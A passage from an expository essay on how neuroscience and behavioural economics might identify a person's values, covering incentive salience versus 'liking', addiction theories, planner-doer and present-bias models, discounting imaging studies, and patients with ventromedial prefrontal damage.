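The formula adds log κ to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by κ. Multiplying −2 by a number above 1 would have made it more negative, and the formula would have predicted that the lever repelled the rats even more strongly.

As written, though, the formula does not specify which cues the bodily state affects. If log κ applied equally to every cue, the value of the lever that predicted nothing would have risen from 0 to 3.9, making it more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored it. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the saltiness that followed one lever, and that the deficiency made saltiness newly valuable. Much of this explanation depends on a memory that κ does not describe.

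This comes close to planning, since the rats used knowledge of what the lever led to. But a model-based controller would normally rely on how good salt had been in the past, and for these rats it had always been bad. In some earlier experiments, salt-deficient rats did not repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deficient. A rat could thus be drawn to a cue for salt while its plans still reflected the old disgust. If so, a neuroscientist measuring the value of salt to the animal would get different results from the two systems at the same time.

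### Addiction

Many researchers once thought people became addicted because they took drugs to feel good, then kept taking them to escape withdrawal. This does not explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only mild withdrawal. It also does not explain why many relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed another explanation in 1993, and they review the evidence for it in Robinson and Berridge (2024), *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Repeated use of a drug can sensitise the dopamine system, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug and to the cues that go with it. In susceptible people this sensitisation can last for months or years after they stop. If dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", they will want the drug more while their pleasure from it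 stays the same or fades. In the model, suppose two people have enjoyed a drug equally, and the sight of a pipe has a learned value of 1 for both. If κ is 1 for one person and 20 for the other, the pipe's incentive salience is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

Human evidence supports several parts of this account. Volunteers whose dopamine was suppressed in experiments reported wanting rewards, including drugs, less but liking them as much. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of animal and human studies, also concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably affect "liking".

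Marian Fischman's cocaine study shows that people can "want" a drug without being aware that they do. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons gave a placebo and that they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

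"Wanting" also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Brain scans taken mid-flight and during the descent might therefore lead to different conclusions about how much they want to smoke.

Researchers dispute how much of addiction this theory explains. Each of the main alternatives implies something different about what a relapse reveals.

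- On the withdrawal theory, the user is trying to relieve distress. The drug is a means, and what she cares about is feeling normal. Robinson and Berridge reply that many relapses happen without distress, and cite a study in which people who stopped using cocaine had only modest symptoms over 28 days.
- On the habit theory, drug-taking has become an automatic response, and may reveal nothing about what she cares about now. But many users show great ingenuity in raising money and finding a dealer, which a fixed routine cannot explain.
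- On the theory of impaired control, damage or weakness in the frontal lobes prevents her from resisting an urge. Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens, but think that the urge itself comes from sensitised "wanting".

Several of these processes probably operate in the same person. Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and they acknowledge that most people who try drugs never become addicted. Between 25 and 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted. Some heavy drinkers continue to enjoy alcohol, so greater "wanting" may not be the whole explanation for them.

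### How separate the processes are

The salt experiment does not separate "wanting" from "liking". It shows that a cue can become attractive without new learning, but the cue seems to have become pleasant at the same time. In over 80 per cent of the rats, the salt lever drew positive facial reactions as well as approach, even though no brine had been delivered.

Researchers had earlier disagreed about the effects of dopamine drugs. Linda Parker's laboratory reported that pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, gradually reduced rats' "liking" if a taste lasted more than a few minutes. The two sides then re-examined the question together and could not reproduce the evidence that pleasure declined. Berridge and Robinson also listed the euphoria that some dopamine drugs cause as a possible problem for their theory. Such drugs affect other brain chemicals too, so the euphoria may have another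 source, but this also makes it hard to test the theory cleanly with these drugs.

*Putting desire on a budget* reviews evidence that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work but does not make it favour tastier food. When food is free, changing dopamine does not alter which food rats prefer. When the better food takes work, rats with more dopamine work harder for it. The fast mice in the alley could have wanted the cereal more or been more willing to work, because getting it took effort. This matters for reading values from dopamine, since a person may be willing to work harder without caring more about the goal.

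Edmund Rolls, who studies the primate brain, offers a more basic objection. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), genes or learning specify goals, and the same specification accounts for both seeking a goal and the emotion felt on reaching it. Separate specifications would be wasteful, because a species that enjoyed food without seeking it would starve. Rolls treats incentive salience as a narrower effect, in which learned cues draw animals towards rewards.

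In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls reports that most OFC neurons that respond to the taste or texture of a food stop responding once a monkey has eaten its fill of it, but still respond to other foods. The monkey also stops accepting the food, and people who have eaten a lot of one food find it less pleasant. The same cells therefore seem to track both appetite and pleasantness. Rolls adds that the reward system is organised differently in rodents, so rat experiments may be a poor guide to people.

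His argument from evolution gives a good reason to expect the two processes to agree in ordinary conditions. It does not show that one mechanism produces both, because separate mechanisms could share information about the same goal. Feeding a monkey until it is full cannot show whether there are one or two mechanisms, since fullness lowers "wanting" and "liking" together. The rats that would not eat sugar but still licked their lips at it are harder to explain with a single mechanism, although they might have lost the ability to turn a goal into action.

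### Four kinds of utility

Economists have a related distinction. As Berridge and Aldridge note, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated four kinds of utility in 1997. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an outcome to feel, decision utility is the weight it has in her choice, experienced utility is how good it feels when it comes, and remembered utility is how good she later thinks it was. Suppose the cake-eater's evening looks like this:

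| Kind of utility | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 6 | 5 |
| Decision | 9 | 3 |
| Experienced | 4 | 5 |
| Remembered | 7 | 5 |

She chooses cake, though she would have enjoyed the fruit slightly more. She would not predict this before the meal or realize it from memory afterward, so an observer who asked her at either time would conclude that she had chosen well.

Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as a form of decision utility that can surge when a cue appears. The OFC neurons that track subjective value also track decision utility, because experimenters calculated the values from choices. However closely these neurons matched a person's choices, they could not show that the cake she chose disappointed her. Experimenters would need a separate measure of pleasure to show that, and the facial reactions are an attempt to provide one.

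### The case for "liking"

A hedonist, who holds that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, will see "liking" as the better guide to value. Because "liking" is measured independently of choice, a person could turn out to choose one thing and "like" another more, which offers a way out of Hayden and Niv's relativity problem. "Liking" also explains why addiction looks like a misfortune, since a person who spends her savings on a drug she no longer enjoys gives up a great deal for very little.

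But for a hedonist, only pleasure that someone feels counts, and "liking" need not be conscious. Volunteers who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them wanted a drink more afterwards, but noticed no change in their own feelings. If people can have emotional reactions they don't feel, activity in a hedonic hotspot does not establish that someone is enjoying herself. The hedonist would have to check the signal against people's reports of conscious pleasure, and would have to trust those reports.

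Many people also care about things they will never experience. A mother may want her children to flourish after her death, and no measurement of her pleasure would include their flourishing. She might take some pleasure in thinking about it now, but she would not accept a comforting lie as a substitute.

### The case for desire

Someone who thinks a life goes well when a person gets what she wants may look to "wanting" to learn what is good for her. The salt-deficient rats offer some support for this. Their bodies needed salt, and their attraction to the lever reflected that need before any pleasant experience could have taught them about it. An observer who dismissed "wanting" as a bias would have ignored the most useful information about what was good for them.

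The same mechanism produces drug cravings in people who sincerely wish to stop. In the model, a high κ raises incentive salience whether the cause is a salt shortage or years of cocaine use, and the formula has no term for whether that cause is good. An observer has to judge that from other information, such as what the body needs.

A defender of desire can reply that by "desire" she never meant "wanting". Ordinary desires concern states of the world, such as being healthy in old age, and persist when no cue is present. The flight attendant who wants to quit smoking still wants to quit when the cabin lights come on for landing. In Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, too, a desire depends on what the reward system treats as a reward for learning, not on how strongly a cue attracts someone at a given moment. But anyone who replies in these ways concedes that measuring incentive salience does not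 measure the desires that matter.

### The case for endorsement

Philosophers have long contrasted an addict who hates his craving with one who is content to have it. Their dopamine systems might respond equally strongly to the drug, and they might enjoy it equally, yet they don't seem to value it in the same way. On this view, neither "wanting" nor "liking" counts as a value unless the person endorses it after thinking it over. The cake-eater may admit that she craves and enjoys cake but deny that either fact shows what she cares about.

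This view fits the way people talk about temptation, but it is hard to apply beyond adult humans. Rats and newborns seem to have interests, but a rat cannot endorse its appetite for salt, nor a newborn its pleasure in sugar. The view also requires a way to recognise endorsement, and what a person says is not always reliable evidence of it. The insincere woman who values cake would also say, on reflection, that she cares more about her health.

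### The same rat under different labels

Berridge and Robinson can measure what remained and what was missing in the rats that lost their dopamine and would not eat, but these measurements don't settle what the rats value. If the reward function is in "liking", the rats still value sugar, and putting it in their mouths gives them what they value, but their planner no longer acts on that value. If the reward function is in "wanting", the rats no longer value anything, and the sugar only produces a pleasant taste that they do not care about.

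The visitors would agree that the rats will lick their lips at sugar and starve beside it, and they would predict the effects of morphine or a lithium injection equally well. They would disagree only about what a person should do for the rats. A doctor faces a similar choice with an apathetic Parkinson's patient who rates milkshakes as highly as anyone else does but never asks for one. She could restore his dopamine so that he seeks them again, or bring him a milkshake every day, and she cannot tell from his ratings alone which he would care about more.

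## Dual-self models and the search for true preferences

The cake-eater plans in the morning to have fruit after dinner, but in the evening she eats cake. Economists have long modelled people like her as two selves in conflict, one that plans for the long run and one that acts on immediate desires. Some neuroscientists then looked for the two selves in brain scans. If each self had its own circuit, an observer might read her values from the far-sighted circuit and attribute her mistakes to the other.

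### A planner and many doers

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published the best-known model of this kind in 1981. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted it among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics. An earlier version, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), starts from the fact that people pay to restrict their own choices, even though in standard economic theory a consumer can never gain by giving up options. For example, Christmas clubs, a kind of savings scheme, stayed popular through many years in which they paid no interest, although an ordinary savings account looked better in every way.

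Their model divides a person into one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and pursues only satisfaction in that period. The planner spends nothing, and its preferences depend on the satisfaction of all the doers.

Suppose the woman has 9 to spend over three days, and spending c in a day gives her a satisfaction of √c. Left alone, the first doer spends all 9. The planner can restrain it with guilt that grows with spending, so that satisfaction becomes, say, √c − 0.29c. The doer then stops at about 3, because spending more would add more guilt than pleasure. The planner can also impose a rule, for instance by buying an annuity that pays 3 a day and can't be cashed in.

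| Arrangement | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Guilt keeps spending to 3 a day | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| A rule pays out 3 a day | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 5.20 |

Guilt spoils part of what she enjoys, so the rule works better here. But someone else must usually enforce a rule, and nobody can list every legitimate exception in advance. Shefrin and Thaler think many people rely on rules of thumb instead, such as never borrowing. This would explain why some students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, even though they could put the money in a savings account for a sure gain.

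### Present bias

In 1997 the economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, did without the planner. A person in his model values a stream of satisfactions as

value = u₀ + b × (d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + d³·u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the satisfaction of the present period, u₁ that of the next, and so on. The factor d reduces a satisfaction a little more for every period of waiting. The factor b reduces everything that is not immediate, by the same proportion however far off it is. A person whose b is below 1 has a present bias.

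Take b = 0.7 and d = 1, so that there is no other discounting, and count money as satisfaction.

100 today against 120 next week: 100 against 0.7 × 120 = 84
100 in 52 weeks against 120 in 53 weeks: 0.7 × 100 = 70 against 0.7 × 120 = 84

She takes the 100 today, but when both dates are a year away, she prefers to wait for the 120. When week 52 arrives, the 100 is immediate and she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. If b were 1, she would never switch in this way, whatever d was.

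Now suppose that a slice of cake brings a pleasure of 10 and does 12 worth of harm to her health later.

In the morning, the value she places on eating it that evening is 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4, so she plans not to. In the evening, the value is 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so she eats it.

She would pay up to 1.4 in the morning to lock the cake away, and up to 1.6 in the evening for the key.

Laibson treats a person as a sequence of selves, each in control for one period, who play a game against one another. Earlier selves can bind later ones by putting money where it is hard to reach. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, over two thirds of it in forms that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as houses and pensions. These assets pay well over time but poorly if cashed in early. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may make people worse off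 by making such wealth easier to spend.

Whether she is worse off depends on which self we ask. The formula fits at least two pairs of planner and reward function. In the first, her reward function counts pleasure and health equally at all times, and b is a flaw in her planner. In the second, her reward function favours whatever is immediate, and her planner maximises it perfectly in each period. The lecture *Procrastination Talk* (2014) makes the same point in economic terms: present bias is a bias only relative to the standard model of a rational person, who discounts at a constant rate.

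The choices do not even prove that she gives the present special weight. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has shown that a person following a simple procedure could make the same choices. For example, she might treat 52 and 53 weeks as practically the same and choose the larger sum, but treat today and next week as quite different.

### A long-run self that pays for control

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, reintroduce a far-sighted self. This long-run self and a series of short-run selves agree about how good each moment is and differ only in how much they care about the future. The long-run self can change what a short-run self prefers, but doing so lowers satisfaction for both. The size of this loss depends on how much better the most tempting option is than the one the short-run self takes.

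Suppose a diner would get a satisfaction of 6 from cake tonight and 3 from fruit, and fruit would also bring her 4 in later health. With no cost of control, fruit is worth 7 and cake 6, so she eats the fruit. If the cost is a quarter of the gap between the two pleasures, or 0.25 × (6 − 3) = 0.75, fruit is worth 6.25 and she still eats it. If the cost is half the gap, fruit is worth only 5.5, and the long-run self lets her eat the cake. In experiments, people have resisted temptation less well when their minds were busy with another task, which Fudenberg and Levine explain by a higher cost of control. On their account, she may eat fruit when rested and cake when distracted without any change in what she values.

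The model has to specify how far ahead the short-run self looks. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that if the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend too heavily on the timing of decisions, and change when the modeller adds periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run self looks a little way ahead. A neuroscientist searching for an impulsive system faces the same question, since "immediate" might mean this second or this afternoon.

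Fudenberg and Levine cite brain imaging in support of their model. They also say the model can equally well describe a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems, so the mathematics does not require two sets of values.

### Hot and cold modes

In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel model addiction using two modes of decision-making. In the "cold" mode, a person considers every option and consequence. In the "hot" mode, which cues linked with past use can trigger, she takes the drug without weighing her options, whatever her preferences are. Each use makes the hot mode more likely in the future.

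A person in the cold mode may still choose the drug. Suppose it would give her a net pleasure of 3 tonight, and a hot episode next week would cause her a loss of 20. If using tonight raises the chance of such an episode from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and she refuses. If it raises the chance only to 0.2, the expected loss is 2, and she accepts. Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) accordingly describes drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue.

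They support the model with facts about how addicts behave. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes them feel very ill if they drink. Addicts sometimes call a choice a mistake even while they are making it.

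Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, say that their theory gives a clear standard of welfare, which counts a person's cold preferences and does not treat what she does in the hot mode as evidence of what she prefers. This leads to some unusual advice. A tax cannot deter someone who will buy the drug at any price, and they find that in some circumstances a government should subsidise a substance that people already use too much.

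Bernheim and Rangel get a clear standard by describing the hot mode as a state in which an addict can take a drug she does not truly prefer. Other economists have proposed models in which preferences vary with circumstances, so that for an hour after seeing a pipe she really does prefer the drug. Such a model could match her drug use equally well without treating any of it as an error. Bernheim and Rangel's best argument against it is that addicts themselves speak of mistakes. That is a good reason, particularly when an addict says so while using, because then the judgment does not come only from her calmer moments. But it requires us to trust what she says about herself over what she does.

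### Two systems in the scanner

McClure, Laibson and two colleagues reported the most influential search for the two selves in 2004. They scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger one later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the same day to six weeks away, with at least two weeks between the two payments. Each participant received one of her chosen sums on its scheduled date. In some pairs the sooner sum came at the end of the scanning session, and in others both came later.

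The ventral striatum, the medial OFC, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies further back on the brain's inner surface, were more active when money was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions responded equally whether or not money was available that day, and more strongly when the choice was difficult. When participants could have had money that day but chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the first group. When they took the early money, the two groups were about equally active. The researchers linked the first group to b and the second to d, and compared them to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the findings to thirsty participants who chose between small amounts of juice or water available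 minutes apart.

A single signal that followed subjective value could also explain the grasshopper regions, because it would be stronger whenever money was available at once. For the impatient woman in the earlier example, whose k is 1/30, $20 in two weeks is worth only $13.60 today. The researchers had foreseen this explanation and removed the effect of value from their data, and the pattern remained. But they calculated value with a constant discount rate of 7.5 per cent a week, which makes $20 in two weeks worth about $17.30. If participants' real valuations fell more steeply at the start, the correction would have left part of the effect in place.

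Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the alternative to dual-self models in experiments published in 2007 and 2010. They estimated each participant's discount rate and found a single signal that followed it for both immediate and delayed money. The 2007 experiment scanned ten people. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* summarises the result as suggesting that the brain explicitly represents the subjective value of possible rewards.

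The two views make different predictions about two people offered $40 in 30 days. The offer is worth $20 to the woman with a k of 1/30 and about $26.70 to someone with a k of 1/60. If the ventral striatum and its neighbouring regions responded only to immediacy, they should respond about equally to the offer in both people. If they follow subjective value, they should respond more strongly in the patient person. Kable and Glimcher's results support the second prediction. On their account, these regions in an impatient person carry the valuation she acts on, not a more patient one that is overruled.

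Most later imaging favours a shared value signal. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, compared the regions active when people took a smaller reward sooner with the regions that follow subjective value. The vmPFC and ventral striatum appeared in both sets, and only the frontal pole was specific to impulsive choice. No region consistently accompanied the choice to wait. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that the left nucleus accumbens was more active when adolescents chose the later reward, the reverse of what one would expect if it belonged to an impatient self. Its activity may have been higher because people wait only for rewards they value highly. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, vmPFC activity followed the difference in value between the chosen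 and rejected options both when people weighed delays and when they weighed risks, so its role is not limited to choices about delay.

The recent review of the field in *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* still calls the two-system account a parsimonious explanation of impatience. An earlier review, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, found no agreement on what each region contributes. The meta-analysis also cannot show that lateral prefrontal cortex is inactive when people wait, because different tasks may activate different parts of it.

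### Self-control over a single signal

If one region signals value, self-control might work by changing what goes into that signal. Hare and colleagues studied this in 2009 in people who said they were on a diet. Participants chose between a reference food of average taste and healthiness and another food that varied in both (*Computational approaches to predicting treatment response to obesity using neuroimaging*). According to *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, a later study by the same group, successful dieters weighed both health and taste, while unsuccessful dieters did not. Activity in the vmPFC followed the value of the food in both groups. In the successful dieters, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, modulated that signal. The later study also links the dlPFC and its influence on the vmPFC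 to discounting.

In the earlier example, the woman chose cake over fruit when she gave taste four times the weight of health, and fruit when she weighted them equally. On Hare's account, the dlPFC helps move her from the first pair of weights to the second. *Can we have a second helping?* credits the dieter study with encouraging models like this, in which choice depends on one weighted sum whose weights vary with the person, the context and the time. It also warns that influential behavioural findings on self-control have failed to replicate, which is a reason to be cautious about any single experiment in the field.

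When Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt lateral prefrontal cortex, participants chose the immediate reward more often. But how much they said the immediate and delayed rewards were worth to them did not change. The region therefore seems to help people act on their valuations, which must depend on something else.

This is the best experimental evidence for a gap between what a person values and what she does, because one intervention changed her choices but not her ratings. The data don't establish that the ratings show her values and that the pulses made her act against them. Someone who measures value by choices could accept all the data and say that the pulses changed what she wanted, and that she was only repeating a habitual opinion about patience when she gave her ratings.

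Regions other than lateral prefrontal cortex also affect waiting. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports an experiment in which researchers applied magnetic stimulation to a region towards the back and side of the brain. The researchers concluded that this region helps people wait by strengthening their focus on their own future outcomes. If so, some impatience may come from failing to think about next year, rather than from a desire that needs to be overruled.

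The vmPFC does not always represent the final value. In *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, people chose foods while pursuing different goals. Responses in both the vmPFC and the dlPFC changed with the goal, but more clearly in the dlPFC. When the vmPFC kept representing the food's tastiness even though the goal called for something else, the dlPFC may have represented its value instead. This could take extra time, and it was associated with self-regulation effects that did not last once people stopped trying. During such a choice, a scan could show one value for cake in the vmPFC and another in the dlPFC.

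### Reasons to side with the far-sighted self

If further work confirmed two systems, or two values in two regions, many people would say that the patient one holds the woman's true preferences, and they would have good reasons.

Siding with the planner still takes the doers into account. Shefrin and Thaler's model builds the planner's preferences from the doers' satisfactions, and in Fudenberg and Levine's model the long-run self agrees with the short-run selves about how good each moment is. The first doer would leave the other two with nothing to have one good day. If each day of the woman's life matters to her, the planner represents her better than any single doer does.

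People also tend to side with the planner when they can. They buy annuities, ask friends not to lend them money at the casino, and wish afterwards they had stuck to the plan. Few people arrange in advance to stop themselves from making a prudent choice, such as ordering fruit.

A helper also needs a settled answer about what the woman wants. Under Laibson's formula, her preferences about tonight's cake differ between breakfast and dinner, so a helper who follows her current preferences will lock the cupboard in the morning and unlock it at dinner. The preferences she would have with b = 1 stay the same all day, which makes them easier to serve but does not show that they are hers. Many participants who depart from constant discounting in experiments do not think they made a mistake.

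### The controller can be wrong

Shefrin and Thaler found a gap in the case for the planner while discussing Robert Strotz, the economist who first analysed such conflicts in the 1950s. In one example, a man shops for dinner at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish, knowing that he will prefer meat by dinnertime. He has reason to buy fish only if his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one, and coming earlier doesn't make it right. In their other example, a hungry man in a restaurant always orders more than he can eat, but would order the proper amount if he telephoned at three. Here we side with the earlier preference because the man himself recognises the bias. Shefrin and Thaler complete Strotz's theory by supposing that people judge short-run impatience to be excessive. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a plausible one for many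 people.

The assumption that the planner holds a person's true preferences can also be false. Suppose the planner in the three-day example is a miser and lets the doers spend 1, 1 and 7. Total satisfaction is then 1 + 1 + 2.65 = 4.65, less than the 5.20 of an even split. If the second doer ignores the plan and spends 4, leaving 4 for the last day, the total rises to 5. An observer who assumed that the planner held her true preferences would record this as a lapse and help her to prevent the next one. Likewise, a man who starves himself to meet a target weight may have excellent self-control and be harmed by it.

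The food experiments suggest the same thing, since dlPFC activity tracked whichever goal people were pursuing. A region that helps someone stick to a sensible diet would presumably also help her stick to a dangerous one. High activity there may show that she is keeping to a plan, but the plan could be bad, or somebody else could have talked her into it.

### What cold states miss

People can also misjudge their preferences when they are calm. The economist George Loewenstein and others have described projection bias, the tendency to assume that future preferences will resemble present ones. Someone who packs for a long hike just after breakfast, for example, takes too little food. Her later hunger is a hot state, but it is a better guide to how much food she needs than the plan she made when she was full. Similarly, the salt-deficient rats' attraction to the lever was a good guide to what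 they needed.

Hot states also include sympathy. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* extends the hot and cold model beyond consumption, and one of its examples is a picture of a starving child, which arouses the hot self and prompts a donation. If we dismissed every choice made in a hot state, we would dismiss this gift along with the drug use. To count the gift as a true preference but not the drug use, we have to judge the two choices by what they achieve or by what the person would say about them later, rather than by whether the person was in a hot or cold state.

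### Anatomy and authority

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank and the doer to an employee who handles loans. The owner's wishes prevail because he owns the bank, but nothing in the brain corresponds to that ownership. McClure and his colleagues described abstract reasoning and planning for the future as more recently evolved abilities that are unique to humans, but a system with these abilities may still pursue ends that the person would disown. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that reasoning systems can supply different goals for action from the emotional systems, which leaves open which goals should prevail.

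Someone who sided with the doer could accept all the scan results. He would take the vmPFC to show what she enjoys and the dlPFC to be a source of interference, like the guilt that halved her pleasure on the first two days.

Brain evidence becomes useful once we have accepted a standard from outside neuroscience for deciding which choices reflect a person's values. Suppose we agree that the choices a person makes when her control is impaired are not evidence of her values. We might then use a scan or a stimulation experiment to identify those choices. This is roughly how Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience.

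### A conscious servant

Wei Dai's essay *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, written to test proposals for extracting people's preferences, divides a person into an unconscious "master" and a conscious "slave". The master wants health, sex, status and power. The slave controls what the person says and does, and wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master makes it want. The master cannot act directly, so it influences the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its goals. The usual models instead put the conscious, reasoning part of a person in charge, or at least treat it as the part that should be.

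A mathematician built this way would sincerely say that she loves number theory for its own sake. If the master found a quicker route to status, she might decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, unaware of the real reason. She would also refuse a pill like the one the doctor offered the cake-eater, without quite knowing why, because a person who stays at home in bliss has little chance of gaining power. Wei Dai offers this as a toy model and says that it ignores weakness of will entirely. Nobody has shown that the brain contains such a master. But the mathematician's reports, plans and regrets would all come from the slave, so if the model were true, we would still see the same evidence that people side with their own planners.

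Wei Dai considers three ways to describe what the mathematician values. If we treat her as one agent, the master's aims are her real ends and number theory is only a means, yet it seems odd to satisfy a part of her that may have no experiences. We could count only the slave's goals, since the slave is conscious, but then the answer depends on whether we ask before or after she leaves mathematics. We could also look for a compromise between the two, though Wei Dai admits that he does not understand the reasoning for one. What bothers him most about trusting the slave is that its wants at any given time depend partly on chance. One reader saw no problem with this, pointing out that people often fall in love by chance and do not love their partners any less for knowing it.

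## Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Imaging links activity in the vmPFC to subjective value, but it cannot show whether people need that activity to care about things or to choose well. Neurologists study this in people who have lost part of the region to a stroke, a burst blood vessel or surgery for a tumour. Many of these patients keep their intelligence and can say what a sensible or decent person would do, yet manage their own lives badly. They seem to keep their values but lose the ability to act on them.

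### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had lost tissue from both frontal lobes. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of studies of such damage, includes his case. Despite warnings from family and friends, EVR invested all his savings in a home-building business with a former colleague whom their company had dismissed, and went bankrupt. He could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant. He compared seating plans and menus, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

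His basic intellectual abilities seemed unharmed. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that he could also still draw on his social knowledge, although his behavior had changed so much that doctors called it "acquired sociopathy".

EVR's bankruptcy has at least three possible explanations. He may still have wanted a secure future but lost the competence to pursue it. The damage may have changed his values, so that the prospect of ruin no longer troubled him much. Or he may have cared about security as much as before on average, but his concern fluctuated and he signed the papers when it was weak. A trustee would need to know which explanation was right. If only his competence had failed, she could lock up his savings and still serve his wishes. If his values had changed, she would be imposing wishes he no longer had. If they fluctuated, she could ask him on ten different days and follow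 his most frequent answer.

Preserved social knowledge is only weak evidence that his values were intact, because a person can know a community's rules without caring whether anyone follows them. Patients with ventromedial damage may also have gaps in their social knowledge. The 2005 study *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* tested how well people interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. Twenty patients with ventromedial damage did worse than 23 healthy volunteers, while nine patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not. A patient who misses signs of bad faith in a partner's expression may trust the wrong person, even if he values honesty as much as he did before the damage.

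### The Iowa gambling task

In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues studied the problem in the laboratory with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks. Two pay large gains but lose money overall because their losses are even larger, and two pay small gains but make money overall because their losses are smaller. For example, ten cards from a bad deck might pay 100 each but bring 1,250 in losses, for a net loss of 250. Ten cards from a good deck might pay 50 each and bring 250 in losses, for a net gain of 250. Patients with vmPFC damage tended to do poorly.

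Healthy players learn to favour the good decks. According to *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), their skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, also changes before they choose. Damasio proposed that the body gives a warning, which he called a somatic marker, and that patients without it keep choosing badly even though they can reason about the game.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed this in 2004. They argued that healthy players generally know which decks are better by the time they favour them, so conscious knowledge could explain their success without any bodily warning. Messimeris and colleagues add that people with damage elsewhere in the brain also do poorly. The results are hard to interpret because the game mixes certain with uncertain outcomes and the bad decks look good until the losses start. A player could lose money because she does not mind losses, cannot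 work out the odds, or is slow to give up her first impression.

Simpler experiments favour the last of these. When each picture always led to the same reward, patients with vmPFC damage learned about as well as other people. When rewards depended on chance, the results varied between studies. But in most experiments where a good option turned bad, the patients were slow to switch. In a gambling task, patients also rated their winnings as pleasant and showed normal bodily responses to them. These results suggest that the patients still cared about the money but failed to update their knowledge of how to get it.

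### Choosing a food after losing the taste for it

Patients with vmPFC damage also fail to adjust their choices when their own appetite changes, rather than the world around them. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* gave such patients a human version of the test in which monkeys eat their fill of one food before choosing. The patients kept choosing the food they were tired of, although they had learned normally which actions brought which foods and rated that food's pleasantness as healthy people did.

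This is the strongest support for the view that the damage leaves values intact but impairs competence. The patients' ratings show that they had registered the change in their own taste, but they did not act on it when choosing. Like the monkeys with OFC damage, they seem to have trouble basing choices on how much they currently want a food.

The conclusion still depends on treating the ratings as the measure of value. In Kahneman's terms, the patients' experienced utility had fallen while their decision utility had not. Someone who equates value with decision utility would say that the patients still valued the food but enjoyed it less. One study found that patients with vmPFC damage reported less happiness than patients with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. But a larger study of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries found no greater loss of pleasure in those who had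 lost the vmPFC on both sides. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC may carry a signal that follows pleasure without producing it.

### Inconsistent preferences

Learning and risk complicate all these tasks. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah avoided both by asking people which of two famous people, two foods or two colours they preferred. Patients with vmPFC damage made circular choices more often than healthy people, but patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not.

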